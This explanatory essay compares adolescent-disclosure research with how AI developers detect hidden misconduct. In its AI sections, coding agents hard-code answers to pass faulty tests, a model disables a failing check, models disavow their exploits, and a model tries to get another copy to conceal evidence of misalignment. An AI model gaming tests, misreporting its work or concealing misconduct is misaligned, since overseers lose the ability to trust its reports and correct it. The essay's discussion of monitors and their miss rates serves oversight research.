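# Relying on AI systems to disclose their own misconduct: lessons from research on parental monitoring

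## What parents and AI developers cannot watch directly

Developmental psychologists use the term "parental monitoring" for parents' efforts to find out where their adolescent children go, whom they meet and what they do when no adult is present. Companies that build AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots and software agents, must similarly find out whether a model did what its instructions and its developer intended. In both cases, the best source of information about unseen conduct is often the child or model itself. Psychologists have argued since the late 1990s over how much parents learn by watching and asking, and how much their children simply tell them. AI developers now face a version of the same question because several of their methods for catching misconduct depend on what the model itself writes.

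Suppose a fifteen-year-old tells her parents that she is spending Saturday evening at a friend's house, watching a film. The two girls instead go to a party across town with people her parents have never met, and she gets home before her curfew. Her parents see her leave and come back, and both look the same as they would if she had watched the film.

In the AI case, the example is coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave such agents programming exercises with one test altered so that no correct program could pass, which means an honest agent fails. For example, if the exercise calls for a function that returns 12 for some input, the altered test requires 13. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a model from the developer Anthropic, passed 39 of 90 such exercises, each time by writing code to fit the faulty test, for instance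 by adding a line that returns the required value for that one input. Anybody who looks only at the test result sees a pass. This is hidden behavior, meaning conduct by an AI model that breaks its instructions or its developer's intentions and does not show in its answer.

### Ways of finding out

Parental knowledge means how much parents know about their child's whereabouts, companions and activities, however they learned it. *Parental Monitoring* (Stattin and Kerr, 2000), which studied Swedish families, shifted attention from parents' tracking to what children tell them. Questionnaires based on that work treat disclosure, solicitation and parental control as separate sources of knowledge.

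Disclosure is information that a child or an AI system gives about its own conduct, whether or not anyone asked for it. Lionetti, Keijsers and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence of Factorial Validity of Parental Knowledge, Control and Solicitation*, define it more narrowly as spontaneous telling. The broader definition is safer because, as Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point out in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, some adolescents tell only if asked, some tell only part of the story, and parents sometimes force them to tell. Secrecy is deliberately withholding information, and researchers can measure it separately from low disclosure. A girl who never mentions her evenings because nobody at home talks much may tell her parents as little as a girl who keeps a party quiet on purpose, but only the second girl is being secretive.

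Solicitation means asking the child, or the child's friends and their parents, for information. The questionnaire that Lionetti and colleagues used counts chatting with friends who come to the house as solicitation. Parental control here means only rules that require a child to say where they are going, with whom and what they will do. One item asks whether a child who stayed out past curfew has to explain why and say who they were with.

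Hawk, Becht and Branje (2015), in *"Snooping" as a Distinct Parental Monitoring Strategy*, observe that questions and rules bring in information only if the adolescent complies. A parent can get around this by searching in secret. One mother in *An Exploratory Study Into the Negotiation of Cyber-Security Within the Family Home* reads her twelve-year-old daughter's phone while the girl sleeps, without her knowing. Another mother checks her son's phone with his knowledge, under an agreement. Technology has made looking easier. In *Parental Digital Tracking of Adolescents' School Performance, Location, and Finances*, Boele, Bülow and Keijsers (2026) report that 65.7% of the 525 Dutch parents they surveyed in 2024 tracked their child's location digitally. A tracking app can show parents that their daughter's phone was across town on Saturday evening, but not why she went there.

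A developer has roughly the same options, and the table sets each beside its nearest counterpart in the family.

| How a parent finds out | On the Saturday evening | Nearest AI counterpart | With the coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that nobody asked for | She mentions the party at breakfast | Unprompted report | While working, the agent notes that it wrote a special case for one test |
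| Solicitation | Her father asks about the film, or asks the friend's mother | Questioning | After the task, the user asks what the agent changed and why |
| Parental control | A house rule: say beforehand where you are going and with whom | Standing duty to report | An instruction before the task: if the tests cannot all pass, say so |
| Secret searching | Her mother reads her messages while she sleeps | Inspection of logs or reasoning | Somebody reads the record of the agent's commands, or the text in which it reasoned |

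The coding examples resemble Ghosh's experiments. In a small pilot, one version of the instructions included the sentence about tests that cannot all pass. In the main experiments, Ghosh asked each agent for a final report on "what you changed, why, and anything they should know". One agent replied that its code passed "only because I hard-coded one test input". A program outside the agent's reach kept a signed log of every command.

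That log and the agent's reasoning share a row in the table, but they are different kinds of evidence. The log records what the agent did, while the reasoning is text that the model produced. Reading the reasoning is more like reading a diary, because the reader does not have to ask but still depends on what the writer put down. External monitoring means checking conduct with evidence that does not depend on the model's own account, so it includes the log but not the reasoning.

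The comparison between parents and AI developers is also rough in other respects. A developer shapes an AI system far more directly than any parent shapes a child, and it would be a mistake to apply a finding about one relationship to the other without evidence from both.

### Training by reward, and what monitors read

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in text and produces more text, but it cannot run a command or open a file by itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that an agent is a model inside a surrounding program, called the harness. The harness sends the task to the model. If the reply contains a command, such as an instruction to run the tests, the harness executes it, adds the output to the history of the task and sends the whole history back. This repeats until the model replies without a command.

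Developers train these models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the network to make whatever led to a high score more likely. For coding tasks, the developer supplies a copy of a software project, a description of a fault and tests that the model cannot see. The model earns the reward if its repair passes the tests. No human has to judge the repair, so developers can run this training at great scale.

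But tests of a model's code only approximate what the developer wants. CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, notes that in its own evaluations the evaluator wants the code fixed, while the grading program checks whether the code passes the tests. The same gap exists in training. Gui explains that training reinforces any behavior that satisfies the reward, so it strengthens a trick that gets past the tests just as it would a real repair. Researchers call this reward hacking. In one of CAISI's cases, OpenAI's model o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and it disabled the check instead. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, documents agents that memorized the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the working program.

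Many current models also produce a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), models learn through reinforcement learning to refine this reasoning, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. Reading the chain of thought can help an overseer because a plan to special-case a test may appear there before it appears in the code, though it may not appear there at all. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer, and it can be low even when the text reads well. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes a case in which the network has in effect determined its answer before the reasoning begins, and the reasoning supplies a plausible justification for it.

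A monitor is a person or a second model that examines a model's actions, reasoning or both for signs of misconduct. What it can detect depends on what it can read. In some of OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, the tools the model needed were not working. The model's reasoning identified the problem and sometimes included a plan to disclose it, but the final answer could still present unverified work as complete. A monitor that read only the reasoning could not see that answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a property of a model's behavior from the material it receives, so a monitorability figure means little without knowing what that material was.

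Two error rates describe how well any such method works. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of actual misconduct that the method fails to flag. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. One of Ghosh's methods was a set of fixed rules that scanned the log and the changed files for signs such as edited tests or attempts to reach the network. The rules caught 27 of 55 cheats and missed 28, a miss rate of 51%. They also flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. (All five agents really had tried to reach the network, so the rules were right about the event and wrong only about the cheating.)

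When cheating is rare, even a false-alarm rate of 2.5% can make most flags false. Suppose the same rates held over 10,000 runs, 100 of them cheats. The rules would catch 49 cheats, miss 51, and flag about 245 honest runs. Five out of six flags would be false, and someone would have to review every flag.

Ghosh could calculate a miss rate only because the test had been altered so that every pass was a cheat. In ordinary use there is no such certainty, and cheating that nobody notices goes uncounted. CAISI used an AI tool to search its old evaluation logs and had people confirm the successful cheating it reported, but warned that the tool might have missed cases. Parents, likewise, can count only the lies they have caught.

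### Three reasons a self-report can be wrong

A self-report is a model's statement about its own conduct, motives or compliance. It can omit or misdescribe misconduct for three different reasons: the model did not know about the misconduct, nobody asked, or the model concealed it.

Saying that a model knows something need only mean that it can use the information when it writes its report. A girl cannot tell her parents that the boy who drove her home had been drinking if she never noticed. Similarly, a model may report that it repaired a fault without knowing that its tests never covered the faulty part. Reports about motives are less reliable than reports about actions. If a model came up with its justification after its answer, asking why it chose that answer may simply produce the justification again. But ignorance does not explain every false report. The testing organization METR found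 that models which exploited bugs in its scoring code would disavow such strategies when asked, and *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this as evidence that the models could tell that users did not want this behavior.

Sometimes an agent or a child has information but no occasion to share it. Each of Ghosh's coding sessions ended as soon as the submitted code passed, so there was no report until Ghosh added a step requesting one. The wording of a question also matters. An agent that special-cased one of the tests can truthfully answer yes to "Did the tests pass?", much as the girl can to "Did you have a nice time?"

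Concealment is the explanation that worries overseers most. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and listed concealing misbehavior among its undesirable tendencies. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR included attempts to instruct another running copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning conduct at odds with its developer's intentions. A model can conceal misconduct without lying. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall distinguish lying from keeping secrets and from steering away from a topic, and a model's report can likewise be accurate in every sentence but omit the line of code that would reveal the misconduct.

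An overseer who receives a clean report cannot tell from the report alone whether the model had nothing to disclose, lacked the relevant information, left something out because nobody asked, or concealed it. Each case needs a different remedy. A more specific question may bring out what a model had not been asked about, but it cannot supply information that the model lacks, and a model that is concealing something may answer falsely. Some developers try to change the incentive to conceal, for example with confessions, which are separate self-reports that a model writes after its main answer and that training rewards only for honesty. Others look for evidence outside the model's self-reports.

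How much should someone who has to catch a model's hidden behavior rely on what the model discloses (in self-reports, in its chain of thought or after training for honesty), and how much on external monitoring? And what can we learn about this from the long dispute over how parents come to know what their children do?

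## Tracing what parents know to its sources

For decades, delinquency researchers believed that children get into less trouble when their parents keep track of them. Studies from the 1950s onward reported that parents of antisocial children kept poor track of how their children spent their free time, and later work found less delinquency and drug use among closely monitored adolescents. In *Parental Monitoring and the Prevention of Problem Behavior*, Dishion and McMahon also tied monitoring to children's safety and school achievement, and noted that even prevention programs aimed at parents seldom explicitly targeted monitoring.

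Monitoring was thought to work because a parent who watches and asks will find out about misbehavior or bad company, and can then correct the child or limit contact with those friends. The idea also reached the public. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall recall a television advertisement in which a parent, speaking over scenes of adolescents smoking, says that their own child doesn't smoke and that they know this because they asked.

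### How knowledge came to pass for monitoring

Most of these studies, however, measured what parents knew rather than what they did. Researchers asked adolescents "How much do your parents REALLY know" about their activities and whereabouts, and treated a high score as a sign of close monitoring.

Suppose two girls are asked how much their parents know, and both answer "a great deal". The first girl's father telephones her friends' parents and waits up for her. The second girl's father does neither, but she talks about her friends over dinner. A researcher who relied on these answers would count both fathers as close monitors. If the second girl also stays out of trouble, the researcher would wrongly treat her case as evidence that fathers should telephone other parents.

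Some of the definitions already contained this confusion. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall quote a 1985 definition by Patterson and Dishion that covers both how aware parents are of their child's whereabouts and how much they supervise the child. Supervision is something a parent does, and it may or may not lead to awareness. Many researchers now measure parental knowledge with a nine-question scale that, according to Smetana and Rote (2015), Steinberg and colleagues originally developed to assess how strict parents were.

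Specialists have since largely accepted the distinction. Guilamo-Ramos, Jaccard and Dittus report in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on monitoring, that experts at a 2004 workshop sponsored by the CDC, the US public health agency, broadly agreed that monitoring differs from perceived knowledge and that researchers typically measure the knowledge. Racz and McMahon (2011) reached the same view in their review of the earlier literature. But Tilton-Weaver and Marshall point to many later studies that still used questions about parents' knowledge to argue that monitoring reduces delinquency.

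### The Swedish studies of 2000

Stattin and Kerr wanted to know where parents' knowledge came from, so they measured it separately from three possible sources. They surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and the children's parents. The table gives examples from the four scales, based on the wording that Lionetti and colleagues later used in Italy. Respondents answer on a five-point scale from "never" to "always".

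| Scale | Number of questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Parental knowledge | 9 | Whether parents know what the child spends money on, and where the child goes at night with friends |
| Disclosure | 5 | Whether the child likes to tell parents about evenings and free time; whether the child keeps secrets about free time (scored in reverse) |
| Solicitation | 5 | How often parents ask what happened in the child's free time; when they last had extra time to sit down and listen |
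| Parental control | 6 | Whether the child needs permission to go out on a weeknight; whether parents require an account of spending |

Stattin and Kerr then used multiple regression, a method for estimating how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome while the others stay fixed. In outline, the equation is:

knowledge = b₁ × disclosure + b₂ × solicitation + b₃ × control + error

Each b is a coefficient. For example, b₁ is the expected difference in knowledge between two families that differ by one unit in disclosure but have the same scores for solicitation and control. The error term is the part of knowledge that the three sources don't predict.

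Disclosure predicted what parents knew much better than the other sources did. This held for both children's and parents' answers, for boys and girls, and for children with and without problem behavior. Disclosure was also the source most closely linked to delinquency, with adolescents who told their parents more having broken fewer rules. This link was the closest whether delinquency was measured broadly, as norm-breaking in general, or narrowly, as contact with the police.

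Kerr and Stattin published a companion paper the same year, which used a second Swedish sample and looked at several forms of adolescent adjustment. Disclosure again predicted parents' knowledge better than parents' efforts did. A Swedish summary of the research, *Candid, not monitored children run less risk of becoming delinquent* (2001), explains that parents' control efforts were linked to good adjustment only after the researchers accounted for how controlled the child felt, which was itself linked to poor adjustment. Among adolescents who felt equally controlled, those with more rules were doing better, but a simple comparison of strict and lenient homes would not have shown this.

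The companion paper also contains a result that fits badly with the idea that monitoring matters only because it gives parents information. In *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, Aks, Schwarz-Torres and colleagues (2025) counted nine tests among the companion paper's regressions in which monitoring remained associated with adolescents' adjustment when parental knowledge was held fixed.

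### How to read a coefficient

Researchers usually report standardized coefficients, which let them compare scales with different numbers of questions. These coefficients express every score in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average.

Aks and colleagues tabulate an example from a study by Fletcher and colleagues of 3,998 American high school students. Monitoring, measured as actions that parents take, predicted parental knowledge with a standardized coefficient of 0.31. A family one standard deviation above average in monitoring would therefore be expected to score 0.31 standard deviations above average in knowledge, which is about the 62nd percentile if scores follow a bell curve. If monitoring were the only predictor, it would account for about 10% of the variation in knowledge (0.31 squared). In a subset of 2,568 students, the coefficient was 0.38.

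So monitoring can modestly predict knowledge. But the model that Aks and colleagues examined contains only monitoring, knowledge and an outcome such as delinquency, so the figure of 0.31 does not account for disclosure. Some kinds of monitoring also predict knowledge less well. In a study by Criss and colleagues of 206 young people from low-income American families, solicitation had practically no link to knowledge, with coefficients between 0.00 and 0.01.

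When a regression includes both disclosure and solicitation, the result depends heavily on how strongly the two are correlated. Adolescents whose parents ask more questions also tend to tell them more. Lionetti and colleagues split 1,071 Italian adolescents into two groups and estimated a correlation between disclosure and solicitation of 0.68 in one group and 0.82 in the other, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

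With only these two predictors, the standardized coefficient for solicitation is:

b(solicitation) = (r₁ − r₂ × r₃) / (1 − r₃²)

Here r₁ is the correlation of solicitation with knowledge, r₂ that of disclosure with knowledge, and r₃ that between disclosure and solicitation. Suppose, for illustration, that r₁ is 0.55 and r₂ is 0.70. On its own, solicitation looks like a good source of knowledge. But if r₃ is 0.68, as in the first Italian group, the coefficient for solicitation falls to 0.14, against 0.61 for disclosure. If r₃ is 0.82, as in the second group, the coefficient for solicitation falls to −0.07 and the one for disclosure rises to 0.76.

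What parents learn by asking is the same in both calculations. When two predictors overlap, a regression isolates what each adds beyond the other, and asking may add little beyond telling because it works by getting children to tell. If a father asks about Saturday evening and his daughter answers, the conversation can raise the scores for both asking and telling. A low coefficient for solicitation means that, among parents whose adolescents tell them equally much, those who ask more often do not know much more. The same adolescents might still have told their parents less if nobody had asked.

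### Later waves and other countries

The 2000 studies measured everything at one time. Kerr, Stattin and Burk returned to the question in 2010 with two waves of data, so they could test whether adolescents who disclosed more in the first wave had parents who knew more in the second, after allowing for how much those parents knew at first. Disclosure was again the best predictor of parental knowledge, and parents' own efforts had little or no effect on what they knew.

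The data came from a project that followed young people aged 10 to 18 in one Swedish municipality, and their parents, for five years. The project was funded in 2005, and its later final report (Kerr, 2005, *Bortom föräldraskap*) found that higher levels of monitoring did not predict less delinquency over time. Parents seemed to be reacting to adolescents' problems more than causing them, and one reaction was to monitor less. That would produce a link between low monitoring and delinquency even if monitoring had no influence on delinquency.

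At least one study that followed families over time found parents' efforts more productive. Lippold and colleagues, whose results Aks and colleagues also tabulate, measured monitoring among 780 sixth-graders in rural American communities in the fall and parental knowledge the following spring. The coefficient was 0.29, this time unstandardized, so a one-point difference in monitoring went with a 0.29-point difference in later knowledge.

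Researchers working with a more ethnically diverse US sample replicated the Swedish finding that parents' knowledge relates more strongly to disclosure than to solicitation. When they took adolescents' personalities into account, however, disclosure, solicitation and knowledge generally stopped predicting delinquency. The link with delinquency therefore looks much less secure than the finding about where parents' knowledge comes from.

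Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe similar evidence from the United States, Chile and the Philippines, where parents knew about the things adolescents told them but not the things adolescents hid. In a large Chilean sample, some adolescents told their parents almost everything even though nobody was actively monitoring them. A parent may also learn things from the other parent, since some adolescents confide in only one.

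How well the other sources predict parents' knowledge varies across studies. In the Italian data, disclosure contributed most to knowledge, parental control and low secrecy contributed less, and solicitation had no statistically significant link with it. Kapetanovic et al. (2018), who studied Swedish families with children of about 13, found that all three sources predicted knowledge, with disclosure the strongest. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* (Olsson, Kalin and colleagues, 2025) summarizes research on Swedes born in 2000 and 2001 and also ranks disclosure first. It reports that rules were linked to knowledge too, and that solicitation played a weaker role. Kapetanovic co-wrote that summary, and the two accounts probably draw on the same families, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

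### What the ranking leaves open

Disclosure is therefore well supported as the strongest statistical predictor of parental knowledge. Even Aks and colleagues, who criticize how later researchers thought about monitoring, agree that most of what parents know comes from what their children tell them.

The claim that telling keeps adolescents out of trouble goes a step further. The title of the 2001 Swedish summary suggests it, but offending can also lead to silence. A boy who spent the afternoon shoplifting has an obvious reason to say little about it. The link is also harder to interpret because two of the scale's five questions are really about secrecy.

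These results also do not show that tracking is useless. Stattin and Kerr concluded only that tracking and surveillance are not the best prescription for parents. Their regressions compare families with different existing mixtures of asking, rules and telling, so they do not show what would happen if a particular family stopped asking or dropped its rules. The nine tests in the companion paper also do not rule out that monitoring influences adolescents without adding to what parents know. A teenager who knows that her parents could check her location may stay away from a party even if they never look.

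A different limitation matters more to someone who has to catch hidden behavior. Most of the knowledge questions concern ordinary matters such as homework, spending and friends, and a source can supply most of what a parent knows but none of what the child wants to hide. If a girl goes out on 100 evenings, her parents might learn the truth about 70 from her and another 10 from other people, while she successfully hides the remaining 20. Disclosure would then account for 70 of the 80 evenings they know about, or 88%, and would probably be the strongest predictor of their knowledge in any regression, but it would reveal none of the 20 she hid.

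The questionnaires also measure what parents believe they know, which may be wrong. The parents whose daughter secretly went to a party could sincerely answer that they knew where she was on Saturday evening, and her lie would have helped raise their "knowledge" score. This mistake is unlikely to be rare, since Olsson and colleagues report that parents often overestimate both how much they know and how much their children communicate. It is some reassurance that parents' and children's answers agree on the overall pattern, since the children at least know where they were, but neither set of answers is a check against what actually happened.

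### Crediting the source that supplied the information

In the old monitoring studies, researchers measured how much parents knew and credited that knowledge to tracking without checking how parents had learned it. An overseer of AI systems can make the same mistake by crediting a detection rate to one method without checking how the misconduct was found.

Suppose a developer plants 100 opportunities to cheat in a set of coding tasks, and an agent takes every one. A reviewer reads the agent's final reports and the logs of its commands, and identifies 60 of the cheats. The developer might announce that its log review catches 60% of cheating. But suppose the reviewer also noted where the evidence for each one turned up:

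| Where the reviewer found evidence | Cheats |
|---|---|
| In both the report and the log | 25 |
| Only in the report | 20 |
| Only in the log | 15 |
| In neither | 40 |

Reviewers can detect 40 cases from the log alone and 45 from the report alone, but the 45 depend on the agent continuing to write down what it did. If the next version of the agent stops admitting to cheating, the miss rate will rise from 40% to 60%, even with the same review procedure. The overall detection rate of 60% doesn't show this dependence, much as the old monitoring score didn't show how much of what parents knew came from their children telling them.

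The 25 cheats in the first row cannot be credited to either source alone, and adding 45 to 40 would count them twice. The developer can address this by repeating the review with one source removed, as researchers do when they vary what an AI monitor can read. This directly tests what happens without that source, which the Swedish regressions could not do. The developer can fill in the last row only because it planted the cheats.

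The reviewer should also record what prompted each disclosure. Ghosh's agents wrote final reports only on request, so any admission in a report resulted partly from the request. If a developer credits the admissions entirely to the agent's openness and stops requesting reports to save time, it may lose the admissions too.

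## Testing whether disclosure or monitoring prevents trouble

Much of the dispute since 2000 has been about whether adolescents' disclosure, or parents' questions and rules, changes what adolescents go on to do. Showing that parents learn most of what they know from disclosure would not settle this.

The links in dispute are small. *Associations of Parental Monitoring and Behavioral Control with Substance Use in Adolescents* (Pinquart and Reeg, 2025) combined 571 studies with about two million participants. When measures of rules, solicitation, disclosure and parental knowledge were grouped together, their average correlation with substance use was −0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in substance use between young people. The correlation was strongest in studies that measured knowledge or disclosure and weakest in studies of solicitation. It was also stronger when the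 same person reported on both parenting and substance use, so part of it may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

Pinquart and Reeg also looked at studies that followed young people over time. Earlier parenting predicted later changes in substance use with a coefficient of −0.08, and earlier substance use predicted later changes in parenting with a coefficient of the same size. They nevertheless conclude that promoting parental knowledge and disclosure in mid-adolescence would be the most promising way to limit substance use. This is good advice only if disclosing more to parents causes adolescents to reduce their substance use.

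### What the disclosure scale measured

Kerr and Stattin described the disclosure in their studies as voluntary. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall call this a mistake, because only one of the five questions on the scale asked whether adolescents were willing to tell. A boy who answers his mother's questions every evening can score high without ever raising a subject himself. According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, Waizenhofer and colleagues were the first to measure unprompted disclosure, in a 2004 study that asked American adolescents what they volunteered to their parents.

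What adolescents say still predicts what parents know, but the criticism weakens any claim that they would have said it unasked.

The scale's two questions about secrecy create a bigger problem for anyone trying to catch hidden behavior, because a girl who keeps secrets can get the same total as one who doesn't. These questions and the three about telling are each scored from 1 to 5, and a high score on secrecy means few secrets. A girl who says little at home but hides nothing might score 2 on each question about telling and 5 on each about secrecy. Another girl who talks about most of her life but conceals her evenings might score 4 on each question about telling and 2 on each about secrecy. Both total 16, so a researcher would record them as equally open.

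A later study, *Cross-Cultural Examination of Links between Parent–Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Psychological Problems* (Kapetanovic, Rothenberg and colleagues, 2020), used separate questions to measure disclosure and secrecy among 1,087 adolescents from 12 cultural groups in nine countries, at about age 13 and again at 15. Both, but especially secrecy, were associated with externalizing problems such as aggression and misconduct in every group. Some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to disclosure may therefore reflect a lack of secrecy.

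Defenders of the Swedish work can fairly reply that this hardly rescues tracking, since keeping a secret is also something the adolescent does.

### How parents influence what they hear

Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler objected in 2004 that readers of the Swedish studies might conclude that parents have little influence. They argued that parents who are warm and keep track of their children create a home in which children talk, so disclosure is partly the parents' doing. Stattin and Kerr had suggested something similar. In Fletcher and colleagues' American data, parents' warmth, monitoring and control all predicted how much they knew, and greater knowledge predicted less delinquency and substance use.

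Fletcher and colleagues assumed that disclosure was the step between what parents did and what parents knew, but they never measured it. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall add that the study measured monitoring and knowledge at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which came first.

Fletcher and colleagues also argued that parenting affects behavior beyond its effect on knowledge. The figures that Aks and colleagues tabulate for monitoring and substance use do not support this argument. In the larger sample, the coefficient was 0.31 between monitoring and knowledge and −0.28 between knowledge and substance use. Their product, −0.09, is the part of the link between monitoring and substance use that runs through knowledge. The remaining direct link was +0.14, so among students whose parents knew the same amount, those with more monitoring used more substances. The two parts add up to +0.05, which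 is close to zero. Parents who already suspect drinking may ask more questions, which would produce a positive link even if the questions did some good.

Soenens, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2006), in *Parenting and Adolescent Problem Behavior*, filled the gap by measuring disclosure. They surveyed 690 Belgian adolescents, whose average age was 17, and 566 of their mothers and 519 of their fathers. They also asked the adolescents to name their three best friends at school and used those friends' own answers about drugs and offending, because adolescents tend to overestimate how similar their friends are to them.

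The study measured parents' responsiveness (warmth and support), psychological control (manipulation through guilt, shame or the withdrawal of affection) and behavioral control. Behavioral control combined clear expectations with efforts to keep track of the child, so it was broader than the rules that Stattin and Kerr called parental control.

Soenens and colleagues then compared three models of how these variables might lead to trouble or prevent it. Each model includes some links between the variables and excludes others, and they judged it by how closely the correlations it implies match those in the data. They ran the comparison four times, using adolescents' answers and parents' answers separately for mothers and for fathers.

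| Model | Links that it allows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through disclosure only | Parenting → disclosure → knowledge → problem behavior | Fitted worst in all four tests |
| Direct link to knowledge | Adds parenting → knowledge | Preferred in three tests |
| Direct link to behavior | Adds parenting → knowledge and parenting → problem behavior | Preferred in one test |

The one exception came from mothers' answers and depended on a single link, between psychological control and friends' substance use. None of the other 11 direct links from parenting to behavior in that test was statistically significant. So the Belgian data offer considerable evidence that parents influence what they know, but little evidence that parenting affects behavior independently of that knowledge.

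In adolescents' answers about their fathers, behavioral control predicted fathers' knowledge mostly directly, while responsiveness predicted it more through disclosure. Responsiveness predicted disclosure with a coefficient of 0.55, compared with 0.10 for behavioral control, and disclosure predicted knowledge with a coefficient of 0.41. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives an indirect link to knowledge of about 0.23 for responsiveness and 0.04 for behavioral control. The direct links were 0.15 for responsiveness and 0.31 for behavioral control.

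Warm fathers seem to know more largely because their children talk to them, while fathers who set expectations and keep track seem to learn most of what they know in some other way. Soenens and colleagues suggest that these parents watch for themselves, or ask spouses, teachers and their children's friends. They didn't measure these sources, so this remains a guess. If it's correct, it supports monitoring, because parents most need other sources for what their children don't tell them.

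The study's data come from one moment, so they can't establish whether disclosure affects problem behavior or the reverse. Soenens and colleagues tested a model in which problem behavior reduced disclosure, and it fitted badly. But as they describe it, parenting in that model could affect disclosure only through problem behavior. Fathers' responsiveness and disclosure correlated at 0.64 in adolescents' answers, so a model without a direct link between them would probably fit badly regardless of how disclosure and problem behavior influence each other. Soenens and colleagues consider influence in both directions most likely.

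### Where asking may do more good

Studies of whole school populations include many adolescents who rarely get into trouble and spend most afternoons at home, so their parents' questions can't prevent much. If asking helps only a minority, an average over everyone could easily hide the benefit.

Laird and colleagues looked for that minority in 2010. They interviewed 218 American families when the children were about 11 and most of them again a year later. According to Tilton-Weaver and Marshall's summary of the main result, mothers' solicitation was associated, from the adolescents' perspective, with decreases in delinquent behavior if the adolescent had a lot of unsupervised time or doubted the legitimacy of parents' authority. The researchers counted adolescents as doubting that legitimacy if they did not think it was all right for parents to make rules about friends and free time, or felt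 no duty to admit breaking such rules. Among adolescents who accepted their parents' authority, asking made no detectable difference.

This is encouraging for monitoring because defiant adolescents can't be relied on to volunteer information. Laird and colleagues' findings also complicate the case for disclosure. Among 11-year-olds who doubted their parents' authority, those who disclosed more to their mothers also reported more antisocial behavior at the time, perhaps because they had more to tell.

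The evidence is fairly thin, though. Mothers' own reports of how much they asked did not predict later changes in behavior. When the researchers included unsupervised time and doubts about authority in the same analysis, only the doubts still clearly changed the effect of asking. The analysis also tested only whether parents' questions predicted children's conduct, so it could not show whether mothers had adjusted their questions in response to that conduct.

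Other research suggests that the right conditions for monitoring are hard to predict. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall describe a 2013 Swedish study of friendship networks that separated two reasons why friends behave alike: adolescents choose similar friends, and friends then influence each other. Parents' questions affected neither process. When parents set more rules, older adolescents tended to choose less delinquent friends, but younger ones tended to choose more delinquent friends. Soenens and colleagues cite research in which control did more to protect Black adolescents, who lived in poorer and more dangerous neighborhoods, than White adolescents. A weak average effect in ordinary Swedish or Belgian families is therefore poor evidence about families at high risk.

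### When good behavior explains the telling

Because offenders have more to hide, disclosure could go with good behavior without influencing it at all. Researchers call this selection.

A hypothetical town of 1,000 adolescents shows how strong this effect can be. Of the 900 who behave well, 80% tell their parents about their evenings, compared with 20% of the 100 who commit offenses.

| | Disclose | Do not disclose | Total |
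|---|---|---|---|
| Well-behaved | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Offenders | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |
| Offenders as a share of the column | 2.7% | 31% | 10% |

In this example, an adolescent who doesn't disclose is more than 11 times as likely to be an offender as one who does. The correlation between disclosure and offending is −0.41, far stronger than the average that Pinquart and Reeg found for substance use. These figures don't depend on disclosure preventing any offenses, though a researcher who saw them might well recommend that parents encourage their children to talk. If a campaign persuaded all 260 silent adolescents to start telling their parents about their evenings, and telling changed nothing else, the town would still have 100 offenders.

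The parents in this town also hear least from the adolescents they most need to hear from. While 80% of the well-behaved adolescents disclose to their parents, only 20% of the offenders do, and those 20 offenders may leave out the offense. If parents instead treated silence as a warning sign, they would suspect 80 of the 100 offenders but also 180 innocent adolescents, so more than two thirds of the suspects would have done nothing wrong.

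The same reasoning applies to AI agents. If agents nearly always report fully when they behave well and seldom do when they cheat, full reports will correlate with good conduct even if asking for them has no effect on cheating.

Real families differ in many ways that could create such a pattern. Pelham, Tapert and colleagues (2023), in *Parental Knowledge/Monitoring and Adolescent Substance Use*, list factors that predict both how much parents know and whether their children use substances, including the child's early temperament, defiance and conduct problems, and the parents' education, drinking and warmth. A callous boy, who feels little guilt or concern for others, might steal more and also see less reason to tell his parents anything. Such differences in personality would explain why disclosure generally stopped predicting delinquency in the American study that took personality into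 account.

Misbehavior can also change what parents do. Keijsers and colleagues (2009, described by Tilton-Weaver and Marshall) followed Dutch adolescents from age 13 to 16. As in Kerr's Swedish project, parents relaxed their control as delinquency rose and disclosure fell.

An experiment that randomly assigned families to more or less monitoring could settle the question. Pelham and colleagues wrote that, for practical and ethical reasons, nobody had run one that isolated the effect of monitoring or knowledge on substance use.

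### Following the same families over time

The next best option is to compare each family with itself. Suppose that Anna normally tells her parents about eight out of every ten evenings, and Ben tells his about three. Anna also breaks fewer rules. An ordinary comparison between families would count this as evidence that disclosure prevents trouble, although Anna may just be more cautious. A within-family analysis ignores the difference between Anna and Ben. It tests whether Anna breaks more rules than usual after a year in which she tells her parents about only six evenings in ten, and whether Ben breaks fewer than usual after a year in which he tells his about five. If Anna's cautiousness stays the same, it can't explain such a change.

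Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, used this method with 1,515 Swedish adolescents, who answered questionnaires once a year for three years, starting at about age 13. Roughly half of the variation in disclosure came from stable differences between families and half from changes within them. The table gives the main year-to-year results, with one coefficient for each of the two intervals.

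| Change from the usual level | Outcome a year later | Standardized coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| More disclosure | Less delinquency | −0.18 and −0.16 |
| More delinquency | Less disclosure | −0.06 and −0.10 |
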